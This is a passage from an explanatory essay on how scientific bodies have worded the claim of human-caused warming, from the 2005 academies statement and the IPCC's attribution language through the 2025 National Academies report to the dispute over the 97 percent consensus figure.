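People with opposed policies said that their side was already doing at least some of what the academies asked. A spokesman for the Democrats on a Senate committee wrote that their energy bill and its amendments did "most of what the Academies recommend", apart from the international study, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *National Academies of Science and Global Climate Change* (2005). The Competitive Enterprise Institute pointed out that President George W. Bush, who rejected emission targets, had called global warming a serious long-term issue, and so had acknowledged the threat as the academies asked. The environmental group Friends of the Earth welcomed the statement but regretted that it contained no targets or timetable, according to *Global warming threat*, a news report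 from the time.

### Objections from Washington and Moscow

The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, announced the joint statement in a press release, *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), that went well beyond the statement itself. In it, the society's president, Robert May, called American climate policy "misguided" and said the Bush administration had consistently refused the advice of the US National Academy of Sciences. As evidence, he quoted a 1992 report in which the US academy called warming a threat "sufficient to justify action now". May followed the quotation with his own words, "by reducing emissions".

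Bruce Alberts, the president of the US academy, wrote to May the next day to express his displeasure. A day later, he told Senator Larry Craig in a letter (National Academy of Sciences, 2005) that he was "very dismayed" by the release, which his academy had not seen in advance. He called it "not an accurate characterization" of either the joint statement or the 1992 report. He didn't tell Craig which passages were wrong, but May had singled out American and British policy for criticism, which the joint statement does not do for any government.

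Alberts stood by the statement itself, which he considered consistent with his academy's earlier reports. The text was detailed enough for anyone to compare it with the press release, so he could reject the release without retracting anything he had agreed to. In 2023, by contrast, the headlines made Bruce Schneier realise that he disagreed with the sentence he had signed.

In Moscow, a council of the Russian Academy of Sciences objected to the signature of the academy's president, Yury Osipov, on the document. Yury Izrael led the council, which dealt with climate change and the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limits developed countries' emissions. At a press conference that the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported on 1 July, he called the signature a "misunderstanding". The council had discussed the document for the first time that day and asked Osipov to withdraw his signature. It still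 considered the Kyoto Protocol scientifically unfounded, ineffective and harmful to the Russian economy. The blogger borislvin reposted the story under its headline, *Российские академики не изменили свою позицию по Киотскому протоколу* ("Russian academicians have not changed their position on the Kyoto Protocol").

Those complaints don't apply to the 2005 statement, which never mentions Kyoto. But Izrael, who was also a vice president of the IPCC, disputed the science too. Bailey (2005), in *Fascinating Source of Climate Change Skepticism*, quotes him as saying, "There is no proven link between human activity and global warming." Someone could hold that view and still accept the word "likely", since a claim can be likely without being proven, but it is much harder to reconcile with the academies' unqualified assertion that increasing greenhouse gases "are causing temperatures to rise". The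 dispute also shows that an academy's signature can be weak evidence of its members' views, because Osipov signed before the academy's own climate council had met to discuss the text.

Kyoto may help explain the wording. The Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* (2001), an earlier joint statement by a different group of academies, called ratifying the protocol a "small but essential first step". Neither the American nor the Russian academy signed it, but both signed the 2005 text. Leaving Kyoto out plausibly won over the Russian academy, since some of its members had advised President Vladimir Putin in 2004 not to ratify. This explanation fits the American academy less well. May told the BBC in 2001 that it had declined to sign because its government had asked it to review the subject and it didn't want to pre-empt the result.

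The academies continued to agree as their advice became more specific. In June 2008 the G8+5 science academies urged leaders to commit to halving global emissions by 2050 and to agree by 2009 on a timetable and funding for plants that capture and store carbon. All eleven academies that signed the 2005 statement, including Russia's, signed this one, and those of Mexico and South Africa joined them. Endorsing the emissions target was not bold, because G8 leaders had already agreed to consider it seriously, but the statement was still more demanding than the 2005 one. Its factual claims were also more exact. It said that the world had warmed by 0.74 °C between 1906 and 2005 and was expected to warm by a further 0.2 to 0.4 °C over the next twenty years.

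### "Incontrovertible"

A drafter can strengthen a statement by claiming more about the world or by expressing more certainty, but doing one often makes it harder to do the other. Cicerone, who succeeded Alberts as president of the US academy, told the Senate that "nearly all climate scientists" believed greenhouse gases had caused "much" of the current warming, which is weaker than the "most" in the 2005 joint statement. For the stronger claim, he quoted a 2001 report by his academy, which called the recent changes "likely mostly due to human activities" and added that natural variability might account for a significant part. *US, British science academies* (2014) reports that the US academy and the Royal Society declared it "more certain than ever" in 2014 that humans are changing the climate. That sentence expresses more confidence than the 2005 one but makes a weaker claim, since it doesn't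 say how much of the change is due to humans.

The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of American physicists, expressed the most certainty. *APS Reaffirms Position on Climate Change* (2008) dates the society's statement to 18 November 2007 and quotes its controversial sentence: "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring." "Incontrovertible" describes only the evidence that the Earth is warming. On the cause, the society wrote that human emissions were changing the atmosphere "in ways that affect the Earth's climate", but it did not specify how much of the warming was due to humans.

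The society thus claimed less about the climate than the academies had in 2005, but more about the evidence. "Nobody could deny that it rained last night" describes the same weather as "it rained last night", but adds that the evidence is beyond dispute. Someone who has seen the puddles but thinks scientists should be free to question anything can accept only that it rained.

In 2009 a group of 160 physicists, including Ivar Giaever, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics, asked the American Physical Society to change its position on climate change. Physics World's *APS rejects plea to alter stance on climate change* (2009) reports that they wanted the text to reflect their doubts about the human contribution to warming, and that the society "overwhelmingly rejected" the request on the advice of a six-person committee. In April 2010 the society's council left the 159-word statement unchanged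 but attached a 743-word commentary, according to Physics Today's *APS clarifies its statement on climate change* (2010).

Giaever resigned on 13 September 2011. In an email quoted in Fox News' *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Resigns Over Global Warming*, he complained that members could discuss "whether the mass of the proton changes over time", yet the society treated global warming as beyond question. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Resignation of Dr. Ivar Giaever from the American Physical Society* (2011) summarises his other reasons. He thought the word "incontrovertible" was contrary to the nature of scientific inquiry, and he noted that temperatures had risen by only 0.8 kelvin in 150 years, during which human health and happiness had improved. Since a rise of 0.8 kelvin is global warming, anyone who accepts that figure accepts everything the disputed sentence claims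 about the climate and can object only to its claim about the evidence.

It is harder to say how much agreement the society lost by using the word. Giaever had wanted changes to the substance in 2009, so he might have resigned over a milder sentence too. The society had 48,000 members when he left, according to AFP's *Nobel physicist quits US group over climate stance* (2011), so the 160 petitioners were about one member in 300. Others may have shared their objection without signing. The word was certainly easy for critics to attack, and it led to years of argument for the society over a claim that few of its members seem to have doubted.

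In 2015, the society sent its members a draft that dropped the word "incontrovertible". Scientific American's *Physicists Battle over the Meaning of "Incontrovertible" in Global Warming Fight* (2015) prints both versions. The draft's main factual claim was that human influences had had "an increasingly dominant effect" on the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Seth Darling, a scientist who had written a book on climate communication, called the new tone "a step back", and the article begins by reporting that the society "no longer believes" the evidence to be incontrovertible. The omission doesn't show this, because the society could leave the word out without rejecting it. The draft also makes a stronger claim about the cause of the warming than the 2007 text, which left room for a human share of only 5 percent, a share that could hardly count as dominant.

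Members of the society found it harder to agree on the cause of climate change. The physicist Steven Koonin led the first drafting committee, which in spring 2014 produced a version that gave human influence and natural variability equal weight, according to an unnamed source in the article. Members of the society's public affairs panel forced through amendments, and Koonin resigned as head of the committee. He then wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the human impact "appears to be comparable" to natural variability. Because the disagreement was about the climate itself, a softer adjective could not have settled it. The society could have avoided it only by leaving out any comparison of the two causes, as it had in 2007.

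### The 2025 report of the US National Academies

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and the agency and many states based regulations on that finding. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2025) responded with a fast-track review of the evidence gathered since 2009. They promised to state the supporting evidence, level of confidence and areas of disagreement for any conclusion.

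In announcing the report, which appeared on 17 September, the National Academies (2025) described the evidence that human-caused greenhouse gases harm people, now and in the future, as "beyond scientific dispute". The physicists' word "incontrovertible" means nearly the same, but they applied it to a much smaller claim, that warming is occurring. The Academies' phrase has to mean that the evidence leaves no good scientific grounds for disagreeing, which a reader can test only by examining the evidence. It can't mean that nobody disagrees, because the US Department of Energy had just issued a draft report at odds with many of the same conclusions, as E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* describes.

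The committee reached five conclusions:

- Human activities are raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, and these emissions are "the primary driver of the observed long-term warming trend".
- Observations "confirm unequivocally" that the emissions are warming the Earth's surface and changing its climate.
- The emissions and the resulting climate change harm the health of people in the United States, for instance through extreme heat and wildfire smoke.
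- The changes in climate also harm people's welfare, through damage to crops, ecosystems, water supplies and energy systems.
- Further emissions will bring further changes, whose expected severity increases "with every ton".

The claim about causes no longer includes the 2005 hedge. The committee also stated that no known natural driver, such as the Sun or volcanoes, can explain the observed changes. It came close to saying that a natural driver that did explain them would overturn the first conclusion.

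*Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (National Academies, 2025) presents scientific evidence but gives no advice. In the preface, the committee's chair, the biologist Shirley Tilghman, wrote that the committee's task was to evaluate the science, "not to make recommendations or advocate for a specific policy". The extinction statement, by contrast, recommends action without giving the factual grounds for it. The report was still relevant to policy, because the EPA was deciding whether to keep its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the National Academies timed the study to meet the agency's deadline for comments.

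The report's sixteen authors included a retired Chevron employee and a former consultant to oil and gas companies, and one of the reviewers had been acting head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration under the first Trump administration, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. Agreement among people with such different backgrounds is stronger evidence than agreement among like-minded colleagues. But the National Academies did not ask the fifteen reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and the reviewers never saw the final draft. The report represents the official position of the National Academies and is not a survey of climate scientists.

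A science academy can warn about climate policy without making any claim about the climate. On 26 January 2026, a steering committee of Israel's science academy wrote to two ministers after reports that the government was considering withdrawal from the UN climate agreements. According to Hayadan's *The National Academy of Sciences warns* (2026), the committee warned that even discussing withdrawal could harm science, the economy and national security, and it asked the government to strengthen Israel's role in international bodies. Someone who doubts that people are warming the planet could agree with that warning, because a country can lose research partners and allies by leaving a treaty on any subject.

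## How the claim that humans caused the warming was made precise

The science academies relied on a sentence in the IPCC's 2001 report when they wrote in 2005 that people had probably caused most of the recent warming. The panel has been revising that sentence since 1995. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) acknowledges that the panel's first report, in 1990, contained little observational evidence that people were affecting the climate.

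### A word found in Madrid

Government delegates must approve the summary of each IPCC report, and in Madrid in 1995 they argued over how to describe the human effect on climate. According to the historian Spencer Weart, the British delegate suggested the word "discernible" to the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, who proposed it to the exhausted delegates, and they applauded. The IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

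An influence is discernible if it can be distinguished from the climate's natural fluctuations. The word does not specify how large the influence is, so scientists who attributed anywhere from a tenth of the warming to all of it to people could accept the sentence. Just before it, the panel wrote that its ability to quantify the effect was limited because the signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability". The 1995 sentence ruled out only the view that any human effect was still too small to detect, and it gave no probability.

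### What "likely" stands for

The 2001 *Summary for Policymakers* (Albritton, Allen and colleagues) tied each likelihood word to a range of probabilities. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) used a longer list of likelihood words with different ranges.

| Word | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | not listed | 95–100% |
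| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | not listed | above 50% |
| About as likely as not (in 2001, "medium likelihood") | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | not listed | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | 0–1% |

In 2001 the probability ranges for "likely" and "very likely" did not overlap, so a scientist who was 95 percent sure of a claim would have had to call "likely" too weak. In the later scheme, anything "very likely" is also "likely", so a scientist who becomes more confident can still accept the earlier claim.

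The percentages are expert judgments of how likely a claim is to be true. They are easy to confuse with the share of the warming that people caused. "It is 95 percent certain that people caused more than half of the warming" is a different claim from "people caused 95 percent of the warming", and either could be true without the other.

### From a share to a temperature

The 2001 report concluded that "most of the observed warming over the last 50 years" was likely due to the increase in greenhouse gases. Unlike the 1995 sentence, this one specifies a share, a period and a cause. A scientist who attributed a tenth of the warming to people could have agreed with the 1995 sentence but not with this one.

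The summary of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) quotes the panel's 2001 claim and makes nearly the same one, but calls it "very likely". It also specifies that the greenhouse gases were "anthropogenic", meaning that they came from human activity. The main change was greater confidence. Someone who put the probability at 80 percent could accept the 2001 sentence but not the 2007 one.

The next version, in IPCC (2013), said it was "extremely likely" that people had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. The panel had replaced "most" with "more than half" and given exact dates. It had also counted all human influences together, whereas the 2007 claim covered only greenhouse gases. This matters because burning fossil fuels also releases aerosols, tiny particles that mostly cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. If greenhouse gases alone had warmed the Earth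 by 0.9 °C, aerosols had cooled it by 0.6 °C, and natural causes had warmed it by 0.4 °C, the total warming would be 0.7 °C. Greenhouse gases would account for more than all of that, which would satisfy the 2007 claim. But people's net contribution would be only 0.3 °C, less than half of the total, so the 2013 claim would be false.

In 2021, Allan and colleagues called it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Ed Hawkins, one of the report's authors, told journalists that this was "a statement of fact" and that every government had agreed to it, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* comparison of the two summaries. The sentence is more certain than its predecessor, but taken alone it claims less, because it does not specify how much of the warming humans caused. A scientist who attributed only a tenth of the warming to humans could accept it. The American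 Physical Society's 2007 statement, which used the word "incontrovertible", had also expressed more certainty about a weaker claim.

The 2021 report made up for this a few lines later, where Allan and colleagues estimated that people had warmed the Earth's surface by 1.07 °C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The observed warming was 1.06 °C. Even the bottom of the likely range is about three quarters of that, whereas the 2013 sentence would have allowed a share of 51 percent. Unlike the 2013 sentence, the 2021 estimate would also be wrong if people had caused 1.5 °C of warming and natural cooling had hidden part of it.

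### How scientists tell one cause from another

In 1995 the panel distinguished detection from attribution. Detection means showing that a change is too unusual to be a chance fluctuation. Attribution means finding its cause, which includes testing rival explanations. A doctor who measures a patient's temperature at 39 °C has detected a fever but has not yet attributed it to a cause.

Scientists compare the observed record, which includes measurements of the air, the sea surface and the deeper ocean, with the results of climate models, which are computer simulations based on the physics of the atmosphere and oceans. In some runs they include only the natural causes that act on the climate from outside, such as changes in the Sun's brightness and volcanic eruptions. In others they add greenhouse gases and aerosols from human activity. For the 2007 summary, the panel compared the record with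 19 natural-only runs from five models and 58 runs with all causes from 14 models. Only the runs that included human causes reproduced the observed patterns of warming, such as the faster warming over land than over the ocean.

A model that exaggerates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols could still match the total warming by luck. Scientists therefore also compare where and when the changes happen, because each cause leaves its own pattern. A brighter Sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom. Extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, because it helps the thin air there radiate heat to space. Aerosols stay in the air only briefly, so they cool mainly the regions near their sources.

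In the last step, scientists find out how much of each pattern the record contains. They use regression, a method for finding the combination of known patterns that best fits a set of measurements:

observed = a × (human pattern) + b × (natural pattern) + noise

Scientists take the patterns from the models and estimate the scaling factors a and b from the record. If a is 1, the human effect is as strong as the models predicted, and if a is 0.5, it is half as strong. The noise is the climate's own variability, which scientists estimate from model runs in which no outside cause changes. They have detected a human influence if the plausible range for a excludes zero. To attribute the change to humans, they also check that the size of the effect agrees with the models, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains in another chapter.

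### The same calculation with three measurements

Three invented numbers are enough to show the method, though real studies use long series of measurements from all over the world. Each number is a change in temperature over fifty years, in degrees Celsius.

| | Land | Sea surface | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Pattern of a brighter Sun | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
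| Observed | +0.8 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Regression picks the a and b that make the squared differences between the fit and the observations as small as possible. With these particular patterns, one can calculate each factor separately, by multiplying the observations by the pattern, adding up, and dividing by the sum of the pattern's squares:

a = (0.8×0.6 + 0.5×0.4 + 1.0×1.0) / (0.6² + 0.4² + 1.0²) = 1.68 / 1.52 ≈ 1.1

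b = (0.8×0.2 + 0.5×0.2 − 1.0×0.2) / (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5

Assuming that the sea covers 70 percent of the planet, the surface as a whole warmed by 0.59 °C. The human pattern accounts for about 0.51 °C and the Sun for about 0.10 °C. The two add up to slightly more than the total because the fit is not perfect.

Now suppose that, in runs without outside causes, each of the three numbers drifts independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The 95 percent range for a is then about 0.95 to 1.26, which includes 1 and excludes zero, so the human influence is detectable. The range for b is about −0.07 to 1.07, which includes zero, so the Sun's influence is not detectable. The range for a means that people caused between 0.44 and 0.58 °C of the warming, and even the lower figure is well over half.

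If measurements had instead shown the stratosphere warming by 0.5 °C, with the same warming on land and at sea, the same formulas would give a ≈ 0.12 and b = 3. People would then have caused less than a tenth of the surface warming, so the claim that they caused more than half would be false.

In reality, the stratosphere cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed. The test is less clean than in the example because ozone loss also cools the stratosphere. Allan and colleagues judged it extremely likely that human-caused ozone loss was the main driver of cooling in the lower stratosphere from 1979 to the mid-1990s. The cooling is still evidence against the Sun as the cause of the warming, but not all of it is evidence for greenhouse gases.

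Other observations could also have refuted the claim. If the surface had warmed because the ocean was releasing heat, the ocean should have cooled, but the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that both the ocean and the atmosphere warmed, at a time when the Sun and volcanoes would probably have cooled them. A large increase in sunlight would have been another plausible explanation, but the IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* put the change in the Sun's heating effect since 1750 at 0.05 watts per square metre, compared with 2.29 for all human causes together.

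The method relies on climate models for both the patterns and the estimate of the noise, which is the climate's natural variability. The regression can correct a model's error in the strength of an effect, but not in its pattern. The panel reported that a human influence would probably still have been detected even if the models had understated natural variability by half or more.

Estimating the effect of each human cause is harder than estimating their combined effect. The 2021 report gives a likely range of 1.0 to 2.0 °C for warming from greenhouse gases and 0.0 to 0.8 °C for cooling from other human causes, mainly aerosols. Both ranges are wider than the range for total human-caused warming, 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The total is better known because it has to match measured temperatures, and strong warming with strong cooling matches them about as well as moderate warming with little cooling.

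### The estimate for 2025

Climate scientists now update the figure every year using the methods of the 2021 report. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. The observed temperature that year was 1.39 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Over 2016–2025, human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C observed.

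Forster and colleagues combine three attribution methods. They average the three best estimates and take the narrowest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covers the 5-to-95 percent range of every method. They call this range only "likely", although its probability is at least 90 percent under each method alone.

A single hot year changes the estimate of human-caused warming very little. In 2024 the observed temperature was 1.51 °C above the baseline, but Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* put the human contribution at 1.36 °C and attributed the difference to El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific) and an unusually warm North Atlantic. Forster and colleagues find that human-caused warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade, but the estimate for 2025 is only 0.01 °C higher than the one for 2024, partly because a revision of one temperature dataset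 slightly lowered the figures for past warming.

### Why a stronger claim did not lose support

Under the entailment rule, strengthening a claim can never win it supporters. The rule compares claims at a single moment, so a claim can still gain supporters over time, as evidence improves, without becoming weaker. Suppose a scientist accepts a claim once she gives it a probability of at least 90 percent. In 2001 she gives 75 percent to "people caused more than half of the warming", so she rejects it. By 2013 she has seen longer records and better models, gives it 97 percent, and accepts it.

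According to the panel's reports, by 1995 researchers had added aerosols to their models and begun to compare patterns as well as global averages. In 2001 the panel had only a few model runs that included natural causes alone, and these could explain some of the warming before 1950 but not the warming after it. By 2007 there were many more such runs, and researchers had found human influence in ocean warming, extreme temperatures and wind patterns.

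Between 1998 and 2012 the surface warmed more slowly than in the preceding decades, and many models had not reproduced the slowdown. The panel attributed about half of it to natural variability and half to weaker heating caused mostly by volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle, but with only medium confidence. It still raised its main claim to "extremely likely", because the models agreed with the overall trend from 1951 to 2012. The slowdown did not last, and according to Forster and colleagues, the decade to 2025 was 0.32 °C warmer than the decade before it.

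Governments kept agreeing to the claim. Delegations from 99 countries attended the session that approved the 2001 summary, and by Hawkins's account no government rejected the word "unequivocal" twenty years later. Counts of published papers measure scientific opinion more directly, but government approval is still some evidence for the claim, because some of these governments depend on oil exports and had strong reason to object if they could show it was weak.

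The 2023 extinction statement won broad support by leaving out the points on which its signatories disagreed. The climate delegates in Madrid did something similar when they chose a word that specified no amount. The IPCC could later replace that word with a share of the warming, and then with a figure in degrees, because researchers had a growing record against which to test their explanations.

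### What a search for agreement can leave out

For the IPCC's 2021 report, governments and experts sent in more than 70,000 comments on the drafts, and government delegates then spent two weeks agreeing on the summary line by line, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. A drawback of this procedure is that delegates and authors may keep only the claims nobody disputes.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the panel's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Their main example was the panel's 2007 summary, which projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea faster, according to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*. The models of the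 time could not simulate this process, although it had already affected sea level over the previous 15 years. Because the upper limit was lower than in the 2001 report, the omission looked like an improvement in knowledge.

The 2007 summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The 2001 summary had given a figure for its possible contribution. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the panel could have asked experts for their own estimates instead of relying on models. Oppenheimer later studied the omission with Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes, using interviews and the panel's documents. Their abstract, which Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, describes how the earlier consensus about this ice sheet broke down between the two reports.

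Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 assessment, and several colleagues replied in *Science* with a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the criticisms misleading and pointed out that the summary's text did warn that faster ice loss could raise the sea further. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that a warning in the text does not make up for a number in a prominent table, because people quote the number and forget the warning. They observed that the 59-centimetre figure was already circulating without qualification.

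Solomon and her colleagues were right that the panel had not hidden the uncertainty, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues were also right about how people read such summaries. The panel has since changed its practice, and its 2021 summary has a separate category for outcomes with a low or unknown probability and a large impact. It says that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high.

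Line-by-line approval does not always remove disagreement either. A footnote in the 1995 synthesis records that China objected to one way of comparing countries' emissions, but the passage stayed in.

If agreement biased the claim about past warming, it probably made the claim too weak. *A probabilistic quantification of the anthropogenic component of twentieth century global warming* tested the panel's 2007 statement that greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. It found a probability above 90 percent that greenhouse gases alone would have caused more warming than was observed between 1950 and 2005, with aerosols offsetting the excess. The panel could have replaced "most" with "more than all" at the same level of confidence.

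## What the 97 percent of climate papers agree on

The IPCC has specified how much of the recent warming people caused, but it has not counted how many scientists agree. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) gives the best-known figure, 97 percent, based on a count of research papers. Critics soon objected that most of those papers support only the weaker claim that people cause some of the warming.

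### Seven levels of endorsement

Cook and colleagues searched a journal database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". They removed papers that were not peer-reviewed, had no abstract or were unrelated to climate, which left 11,944. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, then read the abstracts with author and journal names hidden. Two volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-level scale. They initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. They still disagreed on 16 percent after comparing their reasons, and a third person settled those.

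The team published only combined totals, but it released its data file, so critics could count each level separately. Christopher Monckton, a British critic of climate policy, reported these counts in *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*.

| Level | Position in the abstract | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans are the primary cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | Humans cause warming, with no share given | 922 |
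| 3 | Humans cause warming, by implication only | 2,910 |
| 4 | No position, or the cause is uncertain | 7,970 |
| 5 | The human effect is minimal, by implication only | 54 |
| 6 | The human effect is minimal or absent, with no share given | 15 |
| 7 | Humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

Two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of the warming. Cook and colleagues excluded these, except for about 40 whose authors called the cause uncertain. They estimated that number by rereading a sample. That left 4,014 abstracts. Of those, the 3,896 in the top three rows, or 97.1 percent, endorsed human causation.

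Those three rows cover very different claims. Calling people the primary cause, which the team equated with more than half, rules out a human share of 30 percent, but writing that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change does not. The third row is looser still, because it includes papers that may never mention what caused the warming so far, such as those on storing carbon in soil to limit climate change. Three quarters of the endorsements were of this implied kind, and fewer than 2 percent specified a share.

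The 97 percent agree on slightly more than "people cause some warming". The volunteers who classified the papers counted a paper as a rejection if its author suggested that the human effect was minimal, even though that author accepted some human effect. The endorsing papers are therefore those whose authors treat people as a cause without suggesting that their part is small.

Cook and colleagues made it easy to confuse two claims. In their introduction, they set out to measure agreement that "human activity is very likely causing most" of the current warming, but in their summary, they reported agreement that "humans are causing global warming".

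### From 97 percent to 0.3 percent

Monckton and other critics went back to the definition in the introduction. In *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015; first online in 2013), they took the standard meaning of the consensus to be that people caused most of the warming since 1950, and concluded that only 0.3 percent of the abstracts endorsed it. Monckton explained the calculation in a guest post, *The 0.3% "Consensus"*. The critics started with the 64 abstracts at level 1, removed 23 that they thought did not make the claim, and divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944 abstracts.

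Both percentages come from the same data, and so do several others.

| Abstracts counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any endorsement: 3,896 | Those with a position or stated uncertainty: 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Any endorsement: 3,896 | All abstracts: 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Humans as primary cause: 64 | Those with a position or stated uncertainty: 4,014 | 1.6% |
| Humans as primary cause: 64 | All abstracts: 11,944 | 0.5% |
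| The same, after the critics' rereading: 41 | All abstracts: 11,944 | 0.3% |
| Humans as primary cause: 64 | Those that say whether the share is above or below half: 73 | 88% |
| No rejection of human causation: 11,866 | All abstracts: 11,944 | 99.3% |

The critics got from 97.1 to 0.3 percent by requiring the stronger claim, which made the numerator 95 times smaller, and by putting the silent papers back in, which made the denominator three times larger. Changing the numerator is a fair response to the team's own introduction. The critics also struck out 23 abstracts, which makes little difference to the result, and some of those decisions were probably right. Hobbs (2015), in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, looked at five early abstracts at level 1 and thought that only one clearly belonged there. In one of the others, the authors had found that greenhouse gases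 contributed more than changes in the Sun. Hobbs pointed out that a cause can contribute more than the Sun without producing more than half of the warming, because the climate also varies by itself.

Dividing by all the papers is the weak step, because it counts every author who didn't mention the human share as failing to support the claim. Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust* notes that, by the same arithmetic, only 0.08 percent of the abstracts reject human-caused warming. On that count, 0.3 percent would support the claim that people caused most of the warming, 0.08 percent would reject it and more than 99 percent would take no position. Those figures don't show that scientists doubt the claim.

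Skeptical Science proposes comparing only the papers that take a side on whether people caused more than half of the warming. Using a slightly different version of the data than Monckton did, it counts 65 of 75 abstracts in favour, or 87 percent. This calculation applies the same criterion to the numerator and the denominator, but it uses less than 1 percent of the abstracts. Most of the others come from people who study other subjects, such as fisheries or crops.

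A reader commenting on a post by the economist David Henderson at Econlib suggested adding the abstracts at levels 5 and 6 to the opponents in the denominator, because anyone who thinks the human effect is minimal must also deny that it exceeds half. With the counts above, that gives 64 of 142, or 45 percent. The reasoning about opponents is sound, but the calculation is lopsided because it includes abstracts that implicitly reject the claim and leaves out all those that may implicitly accept it.

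### A claim that sceptics accept

Other critics didn't dispute the 97 percent but thought it proved nothing of interest. A Patriot Post opinion writer remarked in *What's Wrong With the Claim That '97% of Climate Scientists Agree'* that "nearly every skeptic", himself included, could affirm that humans are causing global warming. The climate scientist Roy Spencer told the US Congress that he belonged to the 97 percent. Bjørn Lomborg, a prominent critic of climate policy, wrote that the 97 percent would include virtually everyone he knew in the debate.

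Skeptical Science answered that neither Spencer nor Lomborg was part of the 97 percent. The search had found five papers by Spencer and none by Lomborg. The volunteers rated four of Spencer's papers as taking no position and one as implying that the human influence was small. This answer is correct about the data, but it doesn't address the objection that people who disagree about how much of the warming is human-caused can all accept the sentence "humans are causing global warming".

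Hobbs used a calculation to show why the share of warming caused by people matters for policy. He started with a 2013 estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 2 °C. That estimate assumes that greenhouse gases caused all the observed warming. If they had caused only half, the figure would fall to about 1 °C, and the case for immediate, deep cuts in emissions would be much weaker. A scientist who thinks people caused half the warming and one who thinks they caused all of it could therefore endorse the same sentence but give a government very different advice.

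As with the 2023 extinction statement, people made the claim stronger when they passed it on. A tweet in President Barack Obama's name said that 97 percent of scientists agree that climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous", although the volunteers had not rated danger. Henderson complained that Cook, in a later article with Daniel Bedford, had cited the study as if 97 percent had named humans as the main cause. The economist David Friedman, who had first raised the point, objected that the study had not shown 97 percent agreement on that view. He added in the comments that he was making no claim about how many climate scientists hold it.

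### What silence means

Monckton conceded that more than 0.3 percent of climate scientists might think people caused most of the warming, but he thought it "unscientific to assume that most scientists believe what they have neither said nor written". Cook and colleagues attributed the silence to scientists writing about open questions and seldom restating what everyone in their field accepts. In *Consensus on consensus* (Cook and colleagues, 2016), they argued that counting silence as a lack of support would also mean there is no consensus on plate tectonics, since geologists don't endorse it in every paper.

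Cook's team invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers, and 1,189 of them rated 2,142 papers based on the full text. Volunteers had rated 62 percent of these papers' abstracts as taking no position or expressing only uncertainty, but the authors put only 36 percent of the papers in that group. Many authors had therefore endorsed human causation in a paper without doing so in its abstract. Of the 237 papers that took a side on whether people caused more than half of the warming, 228 (96 percent) supported that view. However, only 14 percent of the invited authors replied, and those who agreed with the consensus may have been more willing to reply.

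Hobbs found another sign that abstracts are a poor record of scientists' opinions. Between 1991 and 2011, the IPCC went from calling the human influence "discernible" to calling it very likely the cause of most of the warming, yet level 1 abstracts stayed between 1 and 2 percent of those with a position. It is much more plausible that scientists don't use abstracts to state their views on attribution than that they ignored two decades of evidence. This makes both the 0.3 percent and the 97 percent figures less reliable as measures of what scientists think.

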